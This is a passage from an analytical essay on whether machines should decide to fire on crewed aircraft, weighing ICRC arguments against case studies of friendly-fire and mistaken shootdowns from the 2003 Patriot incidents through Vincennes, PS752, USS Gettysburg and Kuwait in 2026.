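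Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. A month earlier, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

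There is still no treaty rule on autonomous fire at crewed aircraft, and one is unlikely before 2028. After the conference, the ICRC was still asking for a ban on weapons that directly target humans. If governments adopt its wording, the ban will not cover weapons that target crewed aircraft.

### Should a machine decide to kill a pilot?

The moral case against autonomous weapons is harder to limit in this way. The ICRC gives two kinds of reason for banning those that target people. The first is legal. A soldier on foot can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds, and software that matches shapes and movements may miss the change. This reason is weaker for aircraft, because a fighter jet is still a military target a minute later unless its pilot surrenders by radio, which must be rare.

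The second reason is ethical. In the 2024 submission, the ICRC argues that killing people by a machine process undermines the agency of the person who uses force and the dignity of the person who dies. On this view, someone who kills owes it to the victim to at least face the decision to end a human life. A system that matches sensor readings to a profile cannot do this. The argument applies equally to infantrymen and pilots, so if it is sound, the ICRC needs a further reason to let an autonomous weapon fire on an occupied fighter.

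It is less clear that the machine decides. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The objection must then be that this decision is too general, because the person who activates the system does not know whom it will kill. But an officer who approves a shot at a distant track doesn't know that either, because the officer sees a symbol with a speed and a height. Requiring the officer's consent provides an occasion to ask whether this particular aircraft should be shot down, and makes someone answerable for the decision. That is worth having, but it is much less than the word "dignity" suggests.

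The German ruling on hijacked airliners does not support the argument either, because it protected the dignity of innocent passengers and crew, not that of attackers.

Air defences have fired under human supervision for decades, and defenders of the present arrangement cite this record in reply. The ICRC accepts that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene. But these weapons have mostly been fired at missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, so the record cannot show that it is acceptable to fire on pilots in the same way. Supervision meets the moral objection only if the supervisor has time to think about the track. An operator who watches a target for a minute and lets the system fire has in effect made the decision, whereas one who has only a few seconds to stop it has not.

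A second reply is that a ban covering occupied aircraft could put defenders' lives at risk too. The risk depends on how long it takes to ask for consent. In the earlier example of low aircraft over open sea, the operator had two minutes, enough to run Bertuccelli's quickest check on twelve aircraft in turn but his slowest on only two. The American directive treats a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a single target group, so one approval could also cover eight jets in formation, at the risk that one of them is friendly.

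A ban would weaken the defence more when a ridge hides the raid until ten seconds remain, or when the range of the aircraft's weapons falls in the narrow band where only automatic fire is quick enough. It would also give an attacker a reason to keep pilots in its bombers, or to build drones that look crewed on radar, because either would slow the defence. The defenders could not tell these drones from crewed aircraft, so they would have to seek consent to fire on both. They could still fire automatically on missiles released by either, if the system recognised them as missiles.

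## How did Patriot come to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, and a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft. In both shootdowns the Patriot crews believed they were engaging a missile, so the rules that normally reserve decisions about aircraft for senior commanders were not triggered.

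| | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March (23 March local time) | 24 March | 2 April |
| Patriot's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Not established | Ballistic missile |
| Patriot's mode | Probably automatic | Not established | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
| Who fired | The Patriot crew, by the official account | The F-16's pilot | A Patriot launcher, after an order from battalion |
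| Time to decide | About a minute, or under 10 seconds (accounts differ) | Not published | Not published |
| Deaths | Two | None | One |

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was a little under 18,000 feet when the missile hit. Neither man had time to eject. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

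The trouble began with the aircraft's IFF transponder. Ground crew tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. The board found no firm evidence that it responded to any challenge after that. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

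Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted identification signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the whole transponder had lost power, it presumably would not have replied in Mode 1 either, so the missing codes may have mattered less than the board thought.

Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed*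 (2004).

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF challenge brought no answer. Although this looked like confirmation, it added little or no new evidence, because the software had already used the missing reply to classify the track.

Someone with a wider view of the sky could have provided a better check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, the doctrinal term for a battery cut off from its headquarters. It thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a fuller picture.

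The rules of engagement, the last safeguard, let the battery fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. The board judged the rules too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The Tornado's route home also made the encounter more likely. The aircraft kept to the speeds and heights in the published procedures, but these were written without accounting for the location of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles.

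The board says the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, gives a figure of less than ten seconds. But Hawley gives this figure while discussing ballistic missiles, and Patriot had not classified the Tornado as one. He also does not say how he arrived at it. The board's figure seems safer.

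A minute is long enough for even the slowest of Bertuccelli's checks on a track. Waiting alone would probably have helped, because the board believed the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training also focused on recognising generic threats and included little on false alarms.

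It is less clear whether anyone approved the shot. The board writes that the crew launched the missile. But Hawley says that after this shootdown commanders put the launchers on standby so that the system could "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that it was already in that mode. If it was, the crew had a minute to veto the launch. They believed what was on the screen, so they would probably have let the missile go whether the system needed their approval or only allowed them a veto.

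US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence and disciplined no one.

Sources disagree about the transponder. According to Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane*, the Pentagon blamed the accident "in major part" on a wrong IFF setting. The British board considered whether the navigator had switched the transponder off, by accident or on purpose, and concluded that he had not. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the Pentagon's explanation altogether.

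### The F-16

In the next incident, a pilot misidentified a Patriot battery. The American news agency AP reported that on 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, the battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar. It was the only anti-radiation missile reported to have hit a Patriot battery in the war.

The Defense Science Board says the attacker believed the battery was an enemy missile system. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot probably knew a ground radar was tracking him but perhaps not whose it was. The expert also thought the pilot did the right thing.

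Nobody has established whether the battery was about to fire. The newspaper says that the radar had locked on in preparation for a launch, whereas Central Command, according to AP, mentioned only the lock. StrategyPage, a military website that gives no sources, published two versions. Its *Air Defense* (2003) entry for 1 April says that Patriot labelled the F-16 hostile but did not fire. By 26 June, the site was reporting that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic.

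Robert Riggs, a television reporter with the battery, remembered a sudden white light. "We all thought we were under Iraqi mortar attack," he said (quoted in The Register, 2004). The story about mortar fire may therefore have started when people mistook the American missile for a mortar attack. Central Command said it was investigating but does not appear to have published any findings.

Patriot radars had locked on to other friendly aircraft. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes Lambeth's history of the air campaign, which describes crews dropping chaff (strips that confuse radar), turning hard and calling AWACS aircraft to get the battery to break its lock. These crews evidently suspected that the radar was American. The F-16's pilot may have had less time to find out, or more reason to think it was Iraqi.

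### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, also named avoiding Patriot as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home, UPI (2003) reported. On 2 April, Patriot shot him down near Karbala as he flew one of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a mission.

Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary of its investigation. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. The reports reinforced one another, and the centre then ordered two missiles launched. Central Command did not explain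 why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

Hawley's account differs. He says the system reported a false track, with no object there at all, which was later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. He also doubts that anyone meant to fire yet. The launchers were on standby because commanders wanted a second look before any engagement. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

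The two accounts of the order may describe the same words, because an order to ready a launcher in automatic mode was in effect an order to fire. Central Command may have summarised the order by its effect. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report, says that soldiers broke standard procedures for launching the missiles. If the copy is accurate, the breach could have been this order, but Central Command gave no details.

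Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* explains how the interference could arise. A radar measures an object's distance by how long its pulse takes to return. If a second radar of the same kind is tracking the same aircraft, the first may pick up the second's pulse reflected off the aircraft and process it as a late echo of its own. In one of Postol's examples, the delay is a tenth of a millisecond, which adds 15 kilometres to the apparent distance. An aircraft 20 kilometres away and 9 kilometres up would then produce a false target, or ghost, 35 kilometres away and nearly 16 kilometres up, in exactly the same direction. For some combinations of aircraft height and distance between the radars, the ghost's speed and rate of descent look like a ballistic missile's.

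Postol called this a guess, and Hawley's brief mention of interference is consistent with it but does not confirm it. If it is right, the second battery's report added very little evidence that the target was a missile. Agreement between two sensors is strong evidence when their errors are independent. If each wrongly reported one aircraft in 10,000 as a missile, both would misreport the same aircraft only once in 100 million. But two radars that interfere with each other can produce the same error together, and the operators had no obvious way to tell a shared error from independent agreement.

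Postol's explanation would also make White's death less of a coincidence. Hawley thinks the interceptor, a newer type with its own radar seeker, searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing and locked on to White's F/A-18, which was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". But the kind of ghost Postol describes appears directly behind the real aircraft as seen from the radar, so an interceptor heading for the ghost could well pass close to the aircraft.

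No published account gives the time the crews had to decide. The crew could also have stopped the interceptor in flight, and an Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thinks the board judged him with hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board considered these failures in light of the amount of air traffic. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile.

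If the system had misread 1 sortie in 10,000 as a missile, a rate chosen purely for illustration, it would have flagged about four friendly aircraft. If it had also recognised those nine missiles, it would have raised 13 alarms, 31 per cent of them for friendly aircraft. An operator who had heard that the system was right about 9,999 flights in 10,000 would be unlikely to expect such a high share of false alarms.

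The friendly share depends heavily on the assumed error rate. It falls to about 4 per cent at 1 error in 100,000 and rises to 82 per cent at 1 in 1,000. It also depends on which missiles are counted. Patriot did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because they were not expected to land anywhere that mattered, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Counting all 15 missiles lowers the friendly share at the original rate to about 21 per cent.

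Patriot had more chances to misidentify friendly aircraft than the number of sorties suggests. About 60 batteries were in the field, and several might detect the same flight, so the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, four false alarms would mean one error in 500,000 sightings. Engineers would struggle to test for a fault that rare before a war.

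Crews still had reason to heed alarms, because at the 1-in-10,000 rate a ballistic missile alarm was more than twice as likely to be real as false. If a friendly aircraft carried two people, firing would make sense under the earlier rule for weighing lives as long as a real missile could be expected to kill at least one person. False alarms at this rate give crews good reason to check a track when they have time, but little reason to hold fire if they can't check.

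The calculation is very different for the Tornado, because if Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every alarm of that type was false, however accurate the software was in general. Nobody could have been sure in advance that Iraq would fire none, but planners knew something about its weapons, and the British board complained that the criteria did not reflect this knowledge.

Hawley's 2007 review counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were friendly fire. That percentage is a weak guide to the next war because, with so few engagements, the result is statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. A pilot's risk of being engaged by a friendly Patriot unit on any one sortie was about 1 in 20,000.

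### Crews trained to trust the system

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried about their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley answered that the crews had mostly done what the Army taught them to do.

He traces the problem to the design. Patriot's developers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what the rest consisted of or whether people could do it. Tests then showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers never completely fixed this, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The developers in effect assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no one tested whether they could.

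The 1991 war should have been a warning. *False Alarms and False Targets*, an official Department of Defense history, includes one participant's account of spending two hours in a hot chemical suit because radar had misidentified returning American B-52 bombers as Scuds. Hawley says the Army instead came home very pleased with Patriot, then cut its crews' training and level of experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated command, but he could not get anyone to act on it.

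By 2003 crews trained largely through what the Army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills". Inexperienced people often held key posts in the batteries and at battalion headquarters. The board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Psychologists have also studied this tendency in experiments.

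Hawley isn't a neutral witness, since the shootdowns proved his 1992 paper right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. A 2006 test of new Patriot software also supports his view. According to Hawley, simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent", although everyone concerned had known about the problem for three years.

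The old training did have some merit. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage or loss of life. A crew that questions every alarm may respond too late to a real missile. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system and operators who trust it. If Patriot had needed to engage 900 missiles instead of nine, the four friendly aircraft in the example would have been less than half a per cent of the alarms. But the Army applied habits suited to heavy attacks in a month when Patriot engaged an enemy missile only about once every three days.

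Trust also explains less about the Tornado than Hawley's general account suggests. A crew needs some reason to doubt the system before it can sensibly overrule it, and this crew received no transponder reply from the aircraft and had almost no outside information. More sceptical operators might still have fired, or they might have waited half a minute to see what the track did next, which the British board judged could have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

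### Machine, crew or organisation?

For the Tornado, the evidence points mainly to the organisation. The aircraft would have survived if its transponder had not failed. But transponders fail in every war, and the Defense Science Board notes that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises before this one. The Board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Patriot's software applied its criteria as written, so the fault lay with the people who had chosen them. The Patriot crew's error was at most a failure to wait, and other people had sent the battery into action without its communications, planned the route and written the rules of engagement.

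Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament in a written statement that no single cause was to blame (Caplin 2004). That is true, but the British board's list of eight contributory factors can make them seem more equally important than they were. In the board's view, a working Mode 4 reply would certainly have prevented the shot. Delay would probably have prevented it, and a fuller air picture would only have made a correct identification more likely.

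The evidence for machine error is stronger in the F/A-18 case. If Hawley is right, Patriot reported a missile where there was nothing, and people at three separate posts were looking at bad data. Riggs, who had been with a different crew when the F-16 fired, described operators wondering whether a target was real or created by the computer, so false tracks also occurred outside this battalion.

A false track did not have to lead to a launch. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had added a safeguard by keeping the launchers on standby, but it worked only if the tactical director remembered what would happen when he took them off standby. He either did not know or forgot. This was a crew error, but Patriot's designers and his commanders had made it easy to commit, because they left a single order that could mean either "get ready" or "fire", depending on a mode setting at another post.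 If Central Command's account is literally correct and the centre deliberately ordered two missiles, the crew bears more of the responsibility, though the false track still came first.

The evidence on the F-16 is too thin for a firm conclusion. The Defense Science Board describes poor information sharing between American systems as a general failing, and it probably contributed here, since neither the pilot nor the battery seems to have known who the other was. The pilot, who was under threat, identified the target himself, decided to attack it and hit his own side's radar. As far as anyone has reported, the decision to fire was not automated.

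## Does a human decision prevent wrongful shootdowns?

A person who must decide whether to fire can still shoot down the wrong aircraft or fail to stop an attacker. Within fourteen months, the crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf each made one of these mistakes. The first crew held its fire and lost 37 sailors, and the second shot down an airliner with 290 people aboard.

### USS *Stark*, 1987

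On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an American AWACS radar aircraft detected an Iraqi jet flying down the Gulf and passed its position to the frigate USS *Stark*. Nobody on the ship was alarmed, because Iraqi pilots often flew this way to attack ships trading with Iran and had never attacked an American warship.

Shortly after nine o'clock the jet turned towards the *Stark*, and the operators missed the turn. The pilot then fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles, the first from about 22 nautical miles (41 kilometres). At 300 metres a second, a missile fired from there takes a little over two minutes to reach the ship. The crew first warned the jet by radio at about the time the pilot fired. A lookout saw the first missile only seconds before it struck, and the ship never fired a weapon.

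Captain Glenn Brindel had the authority to fire in self-defence without asking permission. He had left the combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew fights, and his tactical action officer was in charge there. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, concluded that the rules of engagement allowed the ship to warn the jet in time and, if the pilot ignored the warning, to defend itself before it was hit. Both officers received reprimands and left the Navy.

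Iraq said its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian tanker. If so, the pilot also decided to fire based on a wrong identification.

The crew of the *Stark* had options besides shooting down the Iraqi jet or doing nothing. They could have called the pilot earlier, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear field of fire, or switched the Phalanx gun from standby to automatic mode. In that mode it might have fired at the missiles, which had nobody aboard. But the gun was at the stern and the missiles came from ahead, so the ship's superstructure may have blocked it.

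### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

After the attack on the *Stark*, the Navy encouraged its captains in the Gulf to act sooner against a possible attacker. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 Iranian time an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, and American intelligence had reported Iranian F-14 fighters there and warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday.

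The ship's radar detected the airliner almost immediately. An operator checked its transponder and reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that the airliner had been sending only a civilian code. The operator had left the IFF equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so he had probably received the code from a military aircraft on the ground there.

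Another sailor checked the civilian flight timetable but overlooked flight 655. The crew radioed repeated warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. None of the calls on the civilian distress frequency used the flight's number, and the pilots did not answer.

Captain Will Rogers had the authority to fire. He told his superior that he would engage the aircraft if it came within 20 nautical miles, and the superior agreed on condition that he warn it first. Rogers waited when it reached 20 miles. Someone suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and he raised a hand to show that he had heard. He gave permission to fire when it was about 10 miles away, and two missiles hit the Airbus at 10:24, at a height of 13,500 feet. He had had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after first learning of a possible threat.

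In the last minutes, the crew told Rogers that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. But the Aegis recordings show the airliner climbing steadily the whole time.

Fogarty's team attributed the false reports to stress and to what they called "scenario fulfillment". They thought a sailor who already believed the track was an F-14 had unconsciously changed what he read on the screen to fit an attack, and that others had repeated his reports without checking them. The display made this mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain did not show an aircraft's height, so someone had to read it from a small panel of figures. That panel did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. The investigators recommended changing the display.

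Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma discuss another explanation in *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (2001). The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The nearby frigate USS *Sides* had entered the same aircraft in the shared data network as 4131, and Aegis merged the two records under that number. The network later gave 4474 to a distant American attack jet that was descending. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who still used 4474 to look up the airliner would have read accurate data about the jet instead.

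The two explanations are compatible. A sailor might have looked up the old number once, reported a descent, and then read later figures as confirming it. Under both explanations, Aegis tracked the airliner accurately, and the error came from the people using it or from the way the network reassigned numbers.

Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff and reviewed the investigation, thought no one could say how much the false height had affected Captain Rogers's decision. Rogers also knew that the aircraft was approaching his ship, had not answered and would soon be so close that he might be unable to stop an attack. But the aircraft was climbing steadily along a civil air corridor, as an airliner would, and he never had that information in a usable form.

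Under the earlier rule for weighing lives, the threshold for firing depended heavily on how the crew identified the aircraft. If a real attack would kill 37 people, as on the *Stark*, and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, firing saves lives on average once the chance of an attack exceeds about 5 per cent. With 290 people aboard the aircraft, the threshold is 89 per cent. The crew could not have worked out the higher threshold without first considering that they might have misidentified the aircraft.

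The *Sides* was about 18 miles away with the same aircraft on its radar. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because his crew detected no radar emissions from it and because F-14s were poorly equipped to attack ships. Carlson did not challenge the *Vincennes* before it fired, and he later regretted staying silent. Both captains considered the same track in the same few minutes and only Carlson reached the right decision, but unlike the captain of the *Vincennes*, he was not fighting a gun battle.

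The investigators concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and the Navy punished nobody. The investigators put much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle.

### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Its air defences were then on alert for an American counterattack. The government did not close the airspace over Tehran, and several airliners took off that morning without incident. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left for Kyiv at 06:12, almost an hour late, with 176 people aboard.

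A Tor short-range missile unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was guarding the area. According to the final report of Iran's civil accident investigators, published in March 2021, the crew had moved their vehicle during the night and failed to realign its radar with north, so every bearing on the screen was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the unit but appeared on the screen to the west-southwest.

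A rotation of this kind makes an aircraft appear in a part of the sky where the operator has no reason to expect a departure from the airport. Its speed, height and distance are unchanged, and an approaching aircraft still appears to approach. On the screen, the flight seemed to be coming towards Tehran from outside.

The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message never got through. The unit's standing procedure did not allow him to fire without permission. He fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and fired a second missile about 30 seconds later. The airliner crashed within a few minutes, and everyone aboard died.

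Iran denied for three days that a missile had been involved. When it admitted the shootdown, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard Corps' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. According to the investigators' timeline, the operator had several times as long. He also had half a minute between the two launches to recheck the target, which was climbing and flying well below the speed of most cruise missiles.

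A Canadian forensic team reviewed the evidence because many passengers were citizens or residents of Canada. In its June 2021 report, the team accepted the core of Iran's account, that an operator mistook the flight for a hostile target and fired without permission, and found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shootdown. But it called Iran's official account misleading and superficial. In its view, Iran had explained the operator's mistake at length but said very little about why senior officials left the airspace open, or why the procedures of an air defence force on high alert let one disconnected unit fire on its own judgement.

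The Canadian team had no access to the launcher, the crew or the military's records, so it could not verify the misalignment. Lawyers for some relatives denied that the shootdown was a mistake, and in May 2021 an Ontario judge found that the missile strikes were probably intentional. Iran took no part in that case, so nobody argued the other side. An Iranian military court convicted ten people in 2023 and gave the commander of the Tor unit the longest sentence.

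If Iran's account of the radar is correct, the command link was the most important safeguard. A headquarters with a correctly aligned radar picture would have seen an airliner where one was scheduled to be and where air traffic controllers expected it. The rules required permission to fire, but no equipment in the vehicle enforced this, so the decision was left to the one person who could see only the rotated picture.

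### USS *Gettysburg* and the two Super Hornets

The cruiser *Gettysburg*, which shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, was much better connected than the Tor unit, but several of its connections had failed and the people on watch didn't know. The Navy released its investigation a year later, with names and punishments blacked out.

The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. It had been away on other work and spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the other ships, according to The War Zone. It rejoined them three days beforehand and took no part in planning the carrier's air strike on the Houthis in Yemen.

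Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, follows the investigation through that night, using Greenwich time:

- **About 17:00 on 21 December:** the planned strikes launch. The air defence briefing has not reached every unit, and the air defence commander has not fully approved it.
- **About 18:00 to just after 21:00:** Link 16, the data network on which ships and jets share their positions, is down.
- **Later that evening:** the Houthis respond sooner than expected with drones and missiles, and the group reassigns some returning strike jets to air defence. The *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, telephones his superiors to voice concern about the change.
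- **23:25 to 23:26:** the ship fires two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier.

The people watching the screens on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the two jets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble too, The War Zone reports.

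The IFF failures probably did the most harm. The equipment had broken down repeatedly on the voyage, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes none. The people on duty did not know it was faulty that night, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that all the other evidence makes an unknown track 20 times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. If a working IFF set gets replies from 99 in 100 friendly jets and never from a missile, a track that doesn't reply is five times as likely to be a missile as a jet, which puts the chance of a missile at about 83 per cent. If the set is broken and gets no replies from anyone, the lack of a reply is not evidence and the chance stays at about 5 per cent, but a crew unaware of the fault would still put it at 83 per cent.

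The first jet's crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. It then turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit. A minute later the crew of a second F/A-18, which had just refuelled from the first, saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. After its motor burned out, the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. According to Seck, the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

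Someone had already called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." At about the same moment, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the operators had labelled a missile. The battle watch captain, who supervised the group's operations room, did not order the ship to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The shots were about a minute apart, so even an immediate order might have come too late to protect the second jet. The delay was dangerous mainly because it left the ship free to fire at other aircraft.

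The investigators blamed Hodges most heavily. They found his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025, and Task & Purpose) and concluded that the information available to him, taken together, did not support it. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain his understanding of it. Breaking Defense reports that they faulted people at every level for missing warning signs or keeping quiet about them, and for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's equipment.

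The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is less critical. It lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is wrong. It does not mention the failed IFF or Link 16. One Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the incident.

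The Navy replaced Hodges about a month after the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote in his endorsement of the report that he had himself failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. Hodges made the final decision, but with equipment that others had let deteriorate and a team that had hardly worked with the carrier. The finding against him is still fair, because the investigators concluded that he could have known about both problems and reduced them.

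### The F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. In a statement that day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It said the cause was under investigation.

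A day later, people familiar with the matter said a missile from the ground was no longer the leading theory. They suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The Greek news site Zougla reported in *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* that Reuters could not verify the Journal's account.

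These reports do not quite contradict Central Command's statement, because fighters are part of a country's air defences and Central Command did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air.

Later accounts are stated with more certainty than the evidence allows. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets. The article was about a count by the Congressional Research Service, which relies on news reports and official statements because it has no access to classified assessments. The later edition of that count, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, cites Central Command in its entry for the three jets and does not identify who fired.

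No official finding on who fired, or why, appears to be public. In late September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) said that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. It also mentioned experts who had examined images and thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets.

If the reports about a fighter are right, this is the clearest case of human error here, because a pilot can visually identify another aircraft in a way that a battery's crew can't. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots usually check for a friendly IFF reply and, if there is none, fly close enough to identify the aircraft by eye. He found the incident "perplexing", since an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. He also inferred from the crews' survival that the missiles had come from behind and were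 probably heat-seekers with small warheads.

It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or whether a controller on the ground told him to fire. The last of these matters most for assigning responsibility, because a pilot sent after "three hostile aircraft" has received the identification from someone else, as has a battery officer with a labelled track. In the former pilot's view, if an aircraft is flying without a transponder but shows no hostile intent, there is still no lawful reason to fire, or at least none that pilots are trained to accept.

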